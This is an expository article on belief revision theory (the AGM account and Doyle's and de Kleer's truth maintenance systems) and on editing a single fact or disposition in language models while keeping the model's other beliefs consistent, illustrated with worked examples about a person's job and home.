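# Keeping edited language models consistent when one belief or disposition is changed

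## What it means to change one belief and keep the rest consistent

Belief revision is the study of how a set of beliefs should change when one of them changes. It became a field in the mid-1980s, growing out of philosophers' work on rational belief and computer scientists' work on updating databases. It now also applies to language models, because developers want to correct a fact or alter a behaviour in a finished model without rebuilding it. The correction should update whatever depended on the old fact and leave everything else unchanged.

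Suppose Ana, a nurse, leaves a hospital in Porto for a clinic in Braga, about fifty kilometres away. Anyone who keeps track of her now has to update their beliefs about her employer, her manager and the city she works in. Her birthplace, her nursing degree and the fact that she used to work in Porto haven't changed. The news alone leaves other questions open, such as whether she has moved house or commutes, and whether her salary rose or fell.

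The unsettled facts are easy to forget because they have no correct answer to check against. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a British prime minister who no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. The prime minister could live in several other places, and there is little reason to prefer one.

Which other beliefs should change also depends on why this one is changing. If Ana moved last week, it is still true that Rui was her manager in Porto last year. If she was at the clinic all along and the old record was a mistake, the belief about Rui must be dropped too. Logicians call the first case, where the world changed, "updating", and the second, where the information was wrong, "revision" in the narrow sense. An instruction that says only to record "Ana works at the clinic" could apply to either case.

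### Expansion, retraction and revision

Formal work usually represents a body of beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that already contains everything its members logically imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on such a set:

- Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever follows from p together with K. It removes nothing.
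- Retraction withdraws p without asserting that p is false. The technical literature calls it contraction and writes K ÷ p.
- Revision, written K * p, adds p and removes whatever must go for the result to be consistent.

Learning that Ana has a sister is an expansion. Learning that the source for her job was unreliable calls for a retraction, which leaves us with no view about where she works. The news from Braga calls for a revision, which a standard definition treats as a combination of the other two operations: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. We first withdraw the belief that p is false, then add p.

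Retracting a belief can require retracting others that imply it. Suppose the belief set K holds that Ana is a nurse on the ward, that every nurse on the ward has a licence, and therefore that Ana has a licence. If we remove only the conclusion, the other two sentences still imply it, so we must also remove at least one of them.

### Why logic does not pick the belief to give up

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, illustrates the difficulty with a database about a trapped bird. The database records that all European swans are white, that the bird is a swan, that it came from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. These entries imply that the bird is white, but it is black. Dropping any one of the four restores consistency, and logic alone does not determine which to drop. Most people would drop the generalisation about swans, but they would still have to choose which of its weaker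 consequences to keep. The database could retain "all European swans except this one are white", or only the claim that any exceptions are Swedish.

The dominant theory of these choices is the AGM account, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Its guiding idea is that information is valuable, so a change of belief should give up as little as possible. To retract p, a reasoner finds all the largest subsets of K that do not imply p, chooses the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen subsets share. Logic alone does not determine which subsets are best. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning roughly how useful they are in inquiry, so a law of nature is normally kept over a single observation. Applied mechanically to the swan, this ranking might keep the generalisation and lead us to doubt where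 the bird came from.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AGM rules also allow a system to respond to any contradiction by keeping only the new sentence and its logical consequences. A record-keeper who learned of Ana's new job could discard every other belief without breaking any of the postulates for revision. Later work added relevance conditions to rule this out.

One of the rules, called recovery, may demand too much. It requires that withdrawing a belief and then restoring it bring back all the original beliefs. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. The reader should accept this, but has no reason to go back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter.

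Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that exact AGM revision takes too much computation to be practical for large bodies of belief, and that the theory gives limited guidance on where the ranking should come from.

The ranking often stands in for a record of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob also believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party backs it. When both learn that the party will not back it, Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, but Bob concludes that she won't. They held the same two beliefs before the news, so no one could have predicted the difference from those beliefs alone.

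Gärdenfors treats this as a dispute between two theories. The foundations theory holds that one should keep track of the justification for each belief and drop any belief that loses it. The coherence theory holds that present beliefs should be judged by how well they fit together, whatever their history. AGM falls on the coherence side, while truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, record justifications. These records narrow the choice of what to drop but don't always settle it. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, observes that these systems can trace a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, but that it is much less clear how to choose which assumption to drop. One system had its user choose from the list.

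### How a language model differs from a database

A database stores Ana's employer in a row that a clerk can find, change and check. A language model has no such row because what it has learned lies in its weights. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers arrive at these numbers. In pre-training, they run enormous quantities of text through the network for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model wrongly predicts the next word or piece of a word. Post-training then adapts the model for use. It includes finetuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

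A model trained on a lot of text about Ana will probably name her employer correctly. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, one of the early papers on the problem, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) contrast the explicit entries of a knowledge base with the facts in a network, which are held implicitly and spread over many weights. The training text may also have explained why something is so, but training leaves no list that links a conclusion to its grounds. If asked for a reason, the model will usually produce one, but that reason is another output of the same weights, and nothing guarantees that the original answer depended on it.

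Ordinary training also gives a model little practice in revising its beliefs. Hase and colleagues argue that the pre-training text and the human judgements used in post-training are both fixed, so neither stage requires the model to take in new information over time. Editing a model with a few more steps of word prediction may therefore fail to produce anything like belief revision. However, they cite one piece of evidence that models sometimes learn more during finetuning from sources that have proved informative than from noisy ones.

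Hase and colleagues leave open whether a language model has beliefs to revise. A model might resemble an agent with one view of the world, a database that holds whatever people put in, or a simulator that reproduces the views of many different authors. For studying edits, it is enough to define a model's belief as a claim that the model asserts and uses across many questions and tasks. This definition does not address whether the model has an inner life.

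### Three ways to change a model

Researchers can edit a few weights, train the model further, or put the new fact in the prompt.

A targeted weight edit is meant to change one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The paper traced which parts of the network mattered most when the model recalled a fact about a subject, then changed the weights of one layer in those parts.

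Some simple algebra shows why this can work and how it can do damage. Let W be the layer's weights and let the vector k be the layer's input when the text is about Ana's employer. The layer's output is Wk, and later layers turn that into an answer. To get the new answer the output must be some other vector v, so the edit needs a change Δ such that (W + Δ)k = v. The smallest such change is Δ = rkᵀ/‖k‖², where r = v − Wk is the gap between the new output and the old one. Now consider an unrelated fact with input k′. Its output shifts by

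Δk′ = r (k·k′)/‖k‖².

The edit shifts the other fact in proportion to the overlap between k and k′, so that fact does not change if they are at right angles. ROME's formula also accounts for typical inputs, but the shift still depends on this overlap.

In practice the inputs overlap. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) measured this interference using a value that would be zero for any two facts stored separately, and found non-zero values in every layer of every model studied. For Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, the first-layer value was above 0.95 in all four models compared. Larger models showed less interference.

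Developers can also finetune the model on texts that state or assume the new claim. This is less precise than a targeted edit because the training algorithm determines which weights change. Finetuning is the usual way to change how a model behaves, since a habit such as flattery has no single subject and answer for a targeted edit to change.

The third way, in-context editing, does not change the model's weights. Someone writes "Ana now works at a clinic in Braga" in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question, and the change lasts as long as that sentence is there. A prompt can also withdraw a claim without replacing it, and *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) studies this case. A standard weight edit has trouble withdrawing a claim because it works by supplying a replacement answer.

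In a direct comparison, supplying a new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the model's weights. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, applied a series of edits to an 8-billion-weight reasoning model. A system that looked up the relevant new fact and supplied it as text produced the new answer 90% of the time, against 46% for AlphaEdit, the most successful of the weight edits, and 1% for ROME. On questions whose answers depended on the edited fact, the scores were 45%, 8% and 0%, so even with the new fact supplied as text, the model got more than half of them wrong. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and after weight edits those steps often led back to the outdated fact. The largest models in the study had 14 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading systems, so the scores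 may not carry over to those systems.

### Two kinds of failure

An edit can fail to make changes that it implies, as when a model names Ana's new clinic but still places her work in Porto. It can also make changes that it does not imply, such as altering her birthplace. The implied changes are the edit's ripple effects, and the unwanted ones are its side effects. Ren and colleagues test for missing ripple effects under the name portability and for side effects under the name locality. Both tests are needed because a method could avoid side effects by changing nothing, or catch nearly every implication by changing everything.

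In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights. They used RippleEdits, a set of test questions about the facts surrounding each edit. For instance, if an edit changes a player's team, facts that depend on the team should change too, but the player's nationality should stay the same. On average, 62.5% of the implied changes took place, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same were lost.

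Reducing one failure does not necessarily reduce the other. Of the five methods, AlphaEdit carried through the second-largest share of implied changes (66.8%) but did the most damage to neighbouring facts (71.2%). GLAME, which draws on a graph of related facts, carried through the largest share (68.2%) and did the least damage (54.5%). Huang and colleagues also found more damage where the edit lay close to the preserved facts inside the network, as the algebra above suggests, though they present this as a correlation.

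Both scores require an answer key, so they don't cover the facts an edit leaves uncertain. For example, after Ana's move to the clinic, a careful reasoner would lower the probability that "Ana lives in Porto" somewhat, by an amount that depends on background beliefs about commuting and rents. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had taken a model's background beliefs into account.

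### Dispositions

Developers also want to change dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act or judge in a certain way. For example, a model may tend to agree with whoever is talking to it, or to admit when it is unsure. The values a model expresses, such as putting honesty before politeness, are also dispositions.

Dispositions may depend on one another as beliefs do, because people give reasons for their values. For example, someone who cares about a patient's right to choose has a reason to tell the patient the truth. The AGM account grew partly out of attempts to describe changes in legal codes, and logicians have applied its operations to preferences by treating "p is at least as good as q" as a sentence to add or withdraw. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who applied AGM to norms found that it needed rather extensive modification, and the work on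 preferences also needed changes.

A more basic obstacle is that all of this work concerns sentences. A tendency to flatter is not a sentence, so it doesn't logically imply anything about a tendency to lie. After the edit, there is a right answer about where Ana works, but nobody has a comparable answer for whether a model that has become less flattering should also become blunter about bad news or more willing to refuse a request.

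Dispositions could also change together without one depending on another. Overlapping weights might be enough to cause this, as they are for unrelated facts. Models might also be simulators of the many writers in their training text, which is one of the views that Hase and colleagues consider. Training against flattery might then shift the model towards a different sort of writer, whose other habits would come along too. Finding that two dispositions change together therefore doesn't show that one depends on the other.

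## Doyle's truth maintenance system: recording the reason for each belief

A truth maintenance system records which beliefs support which, so it doesn't need to guess whether one belief depends on another. Jon Doyle developed the idea as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s and published it in a 1979 paper, *A Truth Maintenance System*. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, reviewed twelve years of such systems and concluded that Doyle's seminal idea was probably the general concept of a separate module for managing a program's beliefs, rather than any particular mechanism.

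### The problem solver and the maintenance system

A program built this way has two parts, a problem solver and a truth maintenance system. The problem solver draws inferences. In a program that diagnoses car faults, for example, it might infer from a sparking spark plug that the rotor is turning. It passes a record of that inference to the truth maintenance system, which stores the record and works out what the program should currently believe.

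Johan de Kleer, who later designed a rival system, notes in *An Assumption-Based TMS* that the program never has to repeat an inference, because the stored records act as a cache. He adds that it can draw tentative conclusions of the form "unless there is evidence to the contrary, infer A". Doyle (1977) notes in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* that the records can also be used to construct explanations of a belief for a user.

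The maintenance system treats each belief as a node, a symbol it does not interpret, and connects nodes only as the problem solver has recorded. According to Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, a node can just as well stand for a desire, a rule or a procedure. So the system could maintain a value such as "put honesty before politeness" in the same way as a fact about someone's address. The value would not need to imply anything logically, but somebody would have to record which nodes support it and which depend on it.

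### Nodes, justifications and assumptions

Each node is labeled "in" if it currently has valid support and "out" if it has none. An "out" label does not mean the statement is false. "Anna lives in Paris" and "Anna does not live in Paris" are separate nodes, and both are "out" when the program has no valid support for either.

Support comes from justifications. The main kind, the support-list justification, has three parts, which Doyle writes as (I, O, c). I is the inlist, O is the outlist and c is the consequent, the node that the justification supports. The justification is valid when every node in the inlist is in and every node in the outlist is out. Whenever it is valid, the consequent must be in. Three examples show the range:

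- ({}, {}, job) has nothing in either list, so it is always valid. It makes "Anna has a job in Paris" a premise.
- ({job}, {}, Paris) records an ordinary inference from Anna's job to her living in Paris.
- ({job}, {remote}, Paris) records a default. Anna's job is a reason to think that she lives in Paris, unless the program comes to believe that she works remotely.

Doyle uses "assumption" only for a node that is in because of a justification with something in its outlist, like the default about remote work. This is narrower than ordinary usage because it excludes premises, even though nothing else supports them. An assumption depends partly on the absence of some other belief, so new information can defeat it without anyone deleting a record.

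A labelling of the whole network is "legal" if the consequent of every valid justification is in and every node that is in has well-founded support. The second condition holds if all the in nodes can be listed so that each has a valid justification whose inlist nodes all come earlier in the list. Premises can go first. A node whose only support runs in a circle back to itself cannot be listed, so it must be out.

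### How an update works

Doyle described the updating procedure in words, and Beck (2017) wrote out its core as an explicit algorithm in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*.

When the problem solver adds a justification, the system first checks whether any label could change. If the consequent is already in, or if the new justification is not valid, the system stores the record and stops. Otherwise it goes through four steps:

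1. **Mark the affected nodes.** The system collects the consequent and every node whose current label depends on it, directly or through other nodes. It gives them all a temporary third label, "unknown".
2. **Look for support.** It checks the justifications of each unknown node against the labels that are already settled. If one is valid, the node becomes in and the system notes that justification as its current support. If all of them are invalid, the node becomes out.
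3. **Pass the change on.** Each newly settled label may settle others, so the system rechecks the unknown nodes that the change could affect.
4. **Settle the remainder.** Some nodes may still be unknown because they are waiting for one another. The system labels such a node in only if one of its justifications has its whole inlist in and nothing in its outlist in. For this purpose, an unknown node in the outlist does no harm, but an unknown node in the inlist blocks the justification. If labelling a node in would undercut a label that relied on its being out, the system resets the nodes concerned and tries again.

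The marking step relies on notes that the system keeps about each label. For an in node, the system records a single justification, even if several are valid. For an out node, it records one reason each justification fails, such as an inlist node being out.

Beck points out that Doyle's original description included no explicit way to remove a justification, and supplies one that uses the same four steps. Another way to disable a justification is to include an extra node in its outlist from the start, such as "the job record has been withdrawn", and later make that node a premise. But restoring the justification then requires a new copy with a new outlist node, so the network grows with each restoration.

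### The Anna example

Suppose a program has the following records about Anna (not the nurse Ana of the earlier example):

- ({}, {}, job): Anna has a job in Paris.
- ({}, {}, lease): Anna has a lease on a flat in Paris.
- ({job}, {}, Paris): her job is a reason to believe that she lives in Paris.
- ({lease}, {}, Paris): her lease is a separate reason to believe it.
- ({Paris}, {}, French): if she lives in Paris, she speaks French daily.
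- ({French}, {}, Paris): if she speaks French daily, she lives in Paris.

The last two records form a circle. Doyle observes that most problems naturally produce circular sets of reasons, because two beliefs are often evidence for each other.

At the start, all four nodes are in, and we assume the system has noted the job as the current support for "Anna lives in Paris". The table shows what happens when the problem solver withdraws the job and then the lease.

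| Belief | At the start | After withdrawing the job | After also withdrawing the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna has a job in Paris | in | out | out |
| Anna has a lease in Paris | in | in | out |
| Anna lives in Paris | in, because of the job | in, because of the lease | out |
| Anna speaks French daily | in | in | out |

When the job is withdrawn, the system marks three nodes as unknown: the job, living in Paris, and speaking French. The job has no justification left, so it becomes "out". The lease still justifies "Anna lives in Paris", so that node becomes "in" again with the lease as its new support, and this makes "Anna speaks French daily" "in" again too. In the end, only the job's label has changed. If the system had recorded the lease as the support from the start, it would not have needed to re-examine the other two nodes.

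Withdrawing the lease is harder to handle. The system marks the lease, Paris and French unknown, then labels the lease out. The justifications for Paris from the job and the lease are now both invalid. The one from French depends on French, which in turn depends on Paris, so the search for support ends with both nodes still unknown. In the final step, neither node has a justification whose inlist is fully in, so the system labels Paris out, and French then becomes out too.

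A simpler program might skip the marking step and check each node against the current labels. Paris would have a valid justification because French is in, and French would have one because Paris is in, so the program would keep both beliefs indefinitely, even though nothing outside the circle supports them. That labelling meets the first condition for a legal state but fails the test for well-founded support.

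The program now holds no belief about where Anna lives. It would need a separate justification to believe that she has left Paris. In the terms of the previous section, this is a retraction rather than a revision.

### From a contradiction to a culprit

Revision needs an additional method, because new information can conflict with old beliefs without removing any of their justifications. Doyle used dependency-directed backtracking, which follows the recorded justifications back from the contradiction and considers only the choices that led to it. Ordinary backtracking undoes the most recent choice first, even if that choice had nothing to do with the contradiction.

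Suppose a different set of records places Anna in two cities. Her job with a Paris firm is a reason to believe she lives in Paris, unless she works remotely. A tax record is a reason to believe she lives in Lyon, unless the record is out of date. The problem solver has added the justification ({Paris, Lyon}, {}, contradiction) because it treats the two homes as incompatible. Both defaults are valid, so the contradiction node is marked *in*.

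The backtracker traces the support for the contradiction and finds two assumptions, Paris and Lyon. When some assumptions depend on others, it sorts them by dependence and considers only those at the top of the ordering, to keep the change small. Here neither depends on the other, so both are candidates. It picks one, say Paris, and finds "Anna works remotely" in the outlist of the justification that supports it. It then gives that node a new justification, which in this simple case is ({Lyon}, {}, remote). "Anna works remotely" comes in, so the default about Paris fails and the contradiction goes out.

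The backtracker could equally have picked Lyon and inferred that the tax record was out of date. Doyle compares the sorting step to working out an entrenchment ordering, the ranking used in AGM theory to decide which beliefs to keep. In this example the ranking leaves a tie, and nothing in the records breaks it.

Because the repair is itself a justification, the system can undo it later. If Anna's tax record turns out to be old, Lyon goes out, "Anna works remotely" loses its support, and Paris comes back in. The repair also stays in the network, so the system does not run into the same contradiction again.

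This method makes the program's beliefs less accurate. Nobody reported that Anna works remotely, and the program believes it only because doing so removes a contradiction. More generally, Beck notes that a labelling that is legal after backtracking may not be legal for the justifications the problem solver originally supplied.

Backtracking never removes a premise. If the program had recorded both of Anna's homes as premises, it would have no assumption to defeat, and the contradiction would stay in the network as a belief.

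### What the system does and does not keep consistent

Doyle's system keeps its labels in agreement with the recorded justifications. The name "truth maintenance" overstates what it does. Doyle (1983) was already calling "reason maintenance" a "less deceptive name", and in 1992 he complained that many discussions wrongly credited the system with keeping beliefs consistent.

So the guarantee depends on the problem solver recording its reasons completely and correctly. If it never records that living in Paris and living in Lyon are incompatible, both beliefs can stay in without a contradiction. If it records "Anna votes in Paris" as a premise, although it inferred this from her address, the belief will stay in after she moves away. And if it records a bad inference, the system will apply that inference in every later update.

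The system can also miss conclusions that follow from its records. McAllester gives the example of two constraints, "if P then Q" and "if not P then Q". Q must be true either way, but a method that works through one constraint at a time won't infer Q unless it has already labeled P true or false. Similarly, a program might have records that Anna will stay in Paris if she keeps her job and that she will stay if she loses it. Until it learns which will happen, it has no valid support for the belief that she will stay. McAllester describes the incompleteness of such methods as a compromise between what they can infer and how fast they run.

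### The costs

Doyle's system holds only one labelling at a time, even when the justifications allow several. Suppose Anna is at home unless she is at work, and at work unless she is at home. The justifications then allow two labellings, one with home in and work out, and one with work in and home out. To compare them, a user has to make the system switch from one to the other and relabel every node that the switch affects. De Kleer's system avoids the switching by recording, for each belief, the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

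Doyle designed the update procedure to keep the new labelling as close as possible to the old one when a justification changes. Finding the closest legal labelling takes too long, so the system only approximates it.

Some loops through outlists leave no legal labelling. The smallest example is ({}, {x}, x), which supports x on the condition that x is out. If x is out, the justification is valid and x must be in, but then x has no valid support. Beck shows that the algorithm wrongly labels x as in, as if x supported itself. A slightly longer loop makes the algorithm run forever. For example, a restaurant might be worth visiting unless it is crowded, and crowded if it is worth visiting. The algorithm keeps resetting the two nodes and trying again.

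Beck also found a network that has a legal labelling but on which the algorithm can run forever if it keeps examining the nodes in an unlucky order. Shuffling the order at each attempt solves that problem, but it doesn't help with networks that have no legal labelling.

Without outlists, these difficulties disappear. There is always exactly one legal labelling, and the system can find it by starting from the premises and adding whatever they support until nothing new follows. Doyle says the time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs that appear in the justifications, and is typically much less. For a closely related kind of system, McAllester gives a method whose running time grows in proportion to the total size of the constraints.

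With outlists, the known methods for labelling a network in Doyle's system can take exponential time in the worst case. Charles Elkan proved in 1990 that deciding whether a network has any legal labelling is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed labelling quickly, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems that have no known fast general solution. Beck adds that the problem remains NP-complete when the program already has a legal labelling and adds a single justification, so the old labelling does not, in the worst case, make it easy to find a new one.

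These are worst cases, and a designer can avoid them by giving up defaults. McAllester reports that most practical applications, such as fault diagnosis, used systems without outlists. But a system without outlists has no assumptions in Doyle's sense, and so no beliefs that backtracking can defeat.

### Should a reasoner keep its reasons?

Doyle's system became the standard example of the foundations theory, which holds that people should give up a belief when they lose its justification. The philosopher Gilbert Harman attacked that theory in *Change in View* (1986). According to Feldman's (1989) review of the book, Harman argues that people generally can't remember why they came to believe things, and shouldn't try, because it would fill their minds with information they don't need. The foundations theory would therefore require them to give up most of their beliefs. Harman concluded that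 people should drop a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good.

Psychological experiments lend some support to the descriptive half of this argument. Doyle criticizes Harman's conclusion but accepts that people rarely remember their reasons and often keep a belief after its original evidence has been completely discredited.

Feldman objects that Harman has left out an obvious alternative, which is that a person can lose the original justification for a belief and acquire a new one. Feldman no longer remembered how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were usually right and that nobody had recently corrected him about the governor, which gave him good reason to keep believing it. If he believed that it would be sunny for next Sunday's picnic, but had neither a forecast nor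 any such general reason, the belief would be unjustified, though Harman's rule would let him keep it. Feldman's alternative fits easily into Doyle's system, which can record "my memory for this kind of thing is reliable" as the justification for a belief.

The step from "too hard for people" to "not rational" is also open to doubt. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, finds that Harman repeatedly rejects one of two methods in the book as too hard and concludes that the other must be the rational one. Millgram treats this pattern as a lesson in the pitfalls of such reasoning. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022), in *In Defense of Clutter*, explain that Harman uses his rule against cluttering one's mind with trivialities to argue that people don't have to believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Those consequences are endless, but the justifications in Doyle's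 system are limited because the problem solver adds one only when it draws an inference.

Doyle answers the psychological objection by saying that most of this work aims to build useful programs, not to imitate people. People might even prefer a program that reasons differently from them if it gave them better results. He also distinguishes between recording reasons and following them. A later system he designed with Michael Wellman consulted its stored reasons only when this seemed convenient, so it could keep some beliefs after the reasons for them no longer held.

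Harman had a further complaint, that the foundations theory is not conservative enough because it abandons beliefs that nobody has challenged. Doyle replies that the system can express this kind of conservatism as a default. For any belief α, the designer adds the justification

({}, {"α has been directly challenged"}, α).

If the program about Anna had such a record for "Anna lives in Paris", it would keep the belief even after both the job and the lease were gone, and would drop it only when something challenged it. The system can therefore follow either theory, depending on which justifications its designer puts in. This is a good reply to the objection that the system rules out conservatism, but it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, which was about whether the program should go on believing that Anna lives in Paris.

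### Is a ranking of beliefs cheaper?

Gärdenfors objected mainly that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes a great deal of effort. In a 1990 paper that Doyle quotes, he argued that the benefits are "by far, outweighed by the costs". People's justifications are seldom withdrawn, so most of their beliefs would stay justified even if they kept no records.

Doyle points out that Gärdenfors did not analyze how much work either approach takes. Revising beliefs with an entrenchment ordering can take time exponential in the number of beliefs stored, even if the ordering never changes. The ordering will also have to change, because new inferences alter which beliefs matter most. Doyle argues that if the ordering contains all the information in the justifications, keeping it up to date should take roughly as much work as keeping the justifications up to date, though he admits that he has no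 precise analysis of that work.

This answers the claim that a ranking stores the same information more efficiently, but it bears less on whether the information is worth storing, which depends on how often justifications fail. Gärdenfors himself mentions such a failure in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1992), where a measuring instrument turns out to be malfunctioning and the beliefs based on its readings have to be given up. Without a record of which beliefs came from the instrument, it is hard to see how anyone would find them all. When someone edits a model's beliefs on purpose, it is normal for other beliefs to lose their support.

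Gärdenfors also suggested that separate records of reasons might be unnecessary, because the ranking of beliefs could reveal the reasons. In his example, we believe that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that he is wearing it. If we then withdraw the belief about the rain, whether we keep the belief about the hat depends on how we rank two weaker claims: "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat" and "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat". If the first claim ranks higher, we also give up the belief about the hat, which indicates that rain was the reason for it. On this approach, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second.

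The Anna example shows where this definition fails. If the job is withdrawn, "Anna lives in Paris" stays because of the lease, so the job does not count as a reason. If only the lease is withdrawn, the belief stays because of the job, so the lease doesn't count either. Yet both are reasons for the belief. Doyle raises this problem of multiple reasons in general form, and doubts that any definition based on the relative ranking of the two beliefs and their logical combinations will solve it. Gärdenfors had already acknowledged a different problem, that the definition allows reasons to be circular, but hoped that someone would find a better definition.

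Rankings are also hard to supply, because people judge beliefs by many standards, such as specificity, recency, or the authority of the source, and these standards can conflict. For example, the rules of thumb that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not conflict in the case of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Doyle and Wellman showed that merging such partial rankings into a single one is a form of the problem of combining voters' preferences, for which Arrow's theorem rules out any fully satisfactory method. A justification is easier to provide, because it has the same structure as the inference the problem solver just made.

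Doyle was defending his own invention, but he concluded only that the two approaches had more in common than their supporters thought, and that neither had been shown to contain the other. Pollock and Gillies go further in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, arguing that no theory can succeed if it is based only on a set of beliefs and the logical relations between them. A theory must also take account of the arguments that support those beliefs, and allow for new information to defeat an argument.

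## De Kleer's system: recording the assumptions behind each belief

Doyle's system works out what a program should believe now, but it does not directly show what the program would believe if it gave up one assumption and adopted another. Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox in Palo Alto, often needed to know this when writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program starts by assuming that every component works, and predicts the circuit's behaviour from those assumptions. When a measurement contradicts a prediction, at least one assumption behind the prediction must be wrong, so the program needs to know exactly which assumptions the prediction depended on. It also has to keep conflicting predictions side by side while it decides what to measure next.

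De Kleer published a system that does this in 1986, in *An Assumption-Based TMS*, along with a list of complaints about the earlier design.

### The trouble with a single state

Doyle's system holds only one labelling at a time, which de Kleer calls the single-state problem. If Anna's job is evidence that she lives in Paris and her tax record is evidence that she lives in Lyon, the program can't hold both possibilities at once and compare them.

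Doyle's system also restricts reasoning more than it needs to in order to avoid contradictions. If Paris and Lyon conflict, the program shouldn't draw conclusions that need both, but it could still usefully work out what follows from each alone. Doyle's system allows work on only one of them at a time.

Switching to the other possibility is awkward. According to de Kleer, the only direct way to change an assumption is to introduce a contradiction, which the program can't remove afterwards. The program also can't specify which state to switch to or return to an earlier one.

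Restoring a belief creates another difficulty. Suppose the program was halfway through working out what follows from Anna living in Paris when the contradiction appeared. The conclusions it had already reached return with the belief, but the ones it hadn't reached are still missing. The program must either start again and repeat lengthy computation or continue without the missing conclusions.

De Kleer traces most of these problems to the fact that a justification specifies how a belief follows from other beliefs but leaves implicit the circumstances in which the belief holds. The new system stores those circumstances with each belief. It keeps the justifications but removes their outlists.

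### Environments, nogoods and labels

In this system an assumption is a decision to take something as given, such as the decision to trust the employer's record of Anna's job. De Kleer separates the decision from the belief that it supports, because one decision can support several beliefs. Capital letters stand for assumptions and small letters for other beliefs. The remaining terms build on this one:

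- An **environment** is a set of assumptions. A belief n holds in an environment E if n follows from E together with the recorded justifications J, which logicians write E, J ⊢ n.
- A **nogood** is an environment from which a contradiction follows.
- A **context** consists of the assumptions in a consistent environment and every belief that follows from them.
- A **label** is the set of environments that the system stores with a belief.

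So a label is no longer the single word "in" or "out". The system keeps four things true of every label:

- It is *sound*: the belief holds in every environment listed.
- It is *consistent*: no environment listed is a nogood.
- It is *complete*: every consistent environment in which the belief holds contains one of those listed.
- It is *minimal*: no environment listed contains another.

Minimality keeps labels short. If trusting the employer's record is enough to place Anna in Paris, then trusting both that record and the tax record is also enough, so the label doesn't need to list the larger set.

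A premise has the label {{}}, which contains only the empty environment, because a premise holds whatever the program assumes. If a belief's label is {}, which contains no environments, no consistent set of assumptions supports it. The belief is then out in every context, but as in Doyle's system, being out doesn't make it false.

### How the system computes a label

When the problem solver records a new justification, the system computes the consequent's label from the labels of its antecedents. *Building Problem Solvers* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1993), a textbook on these systems, gives a small example. Belief e has the label {{A, B}, {C}}, belief f has the label {{A}, {D}}, and the system has already recorded {C, D} as a nogood. The problem solver then records that e and f together imply g.

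To support g, an environment must support both e and f. The system therefore takes one environment from each label and merges them, in every possible combination:

| | {A} supports f | {D} supports f |
|---|---|---|
| **{A, B} supports e** | {A, B} | {A, B, D} |
| **{C} supports e** | {A, C} | {C, D} |

The system discards {C, D} because that set is a nogood, and {A, B, D} because it contains {A, B}. This leaves {{A, B}, {A, C}} as the label of g. If g had other justifications, the system would pool the environments from all its justifications before discarding any.

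When a belief's label changes, the system repeats the calculation for every belief that has it as an antecedent. This process ends because there are only finitely many assumptions to combine. When the consequent is the contradiction, the system records each resulting environment as a nogood, then removes it, and any environment that contains it, from every label in the network.

This procedure handles circular reasons without a special check. In the earlier example, Anna's job and her lease each support the belief that she lives in Paris. That belief and "Anna speaks French daily" also support each other. Let J be the decision to trust the record of the job and L the decision to trust the lease. "Anna lives in Paris" gets the label {{J}, {L}} and passes it to "Anna speaks French daily". When the same environments return to "Anna lives in Paris", they add nothing to its label, so the calculation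 stops. Without J and L, both beliefs would have empty labels, because neither would have an environment to pass to the other.

### Confining a contradiction

De Kleer illustrates the main advantage with a program that assumes A and C and has three justifications: A gives b, C gives d, and A and C together give e. We can read A as "the employer's record is current" and C as "the tax record is current". Then b is "Anna lives in Paris", d is "Anna lives in Lyon", and e is "both of Anna's records are current".

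So far there is no contradiction, because Anna might have two homes. Then the problem solver records that b and d contradict each other. The system merges {A} from the label of b with {C} from the label of d and records {A, C} as a nogood.

| Belief | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| b: Anna lives in Paris | {{A}} | {{A}} |
| d: Anna lives in Lyon | {{C}} | {{C}} |
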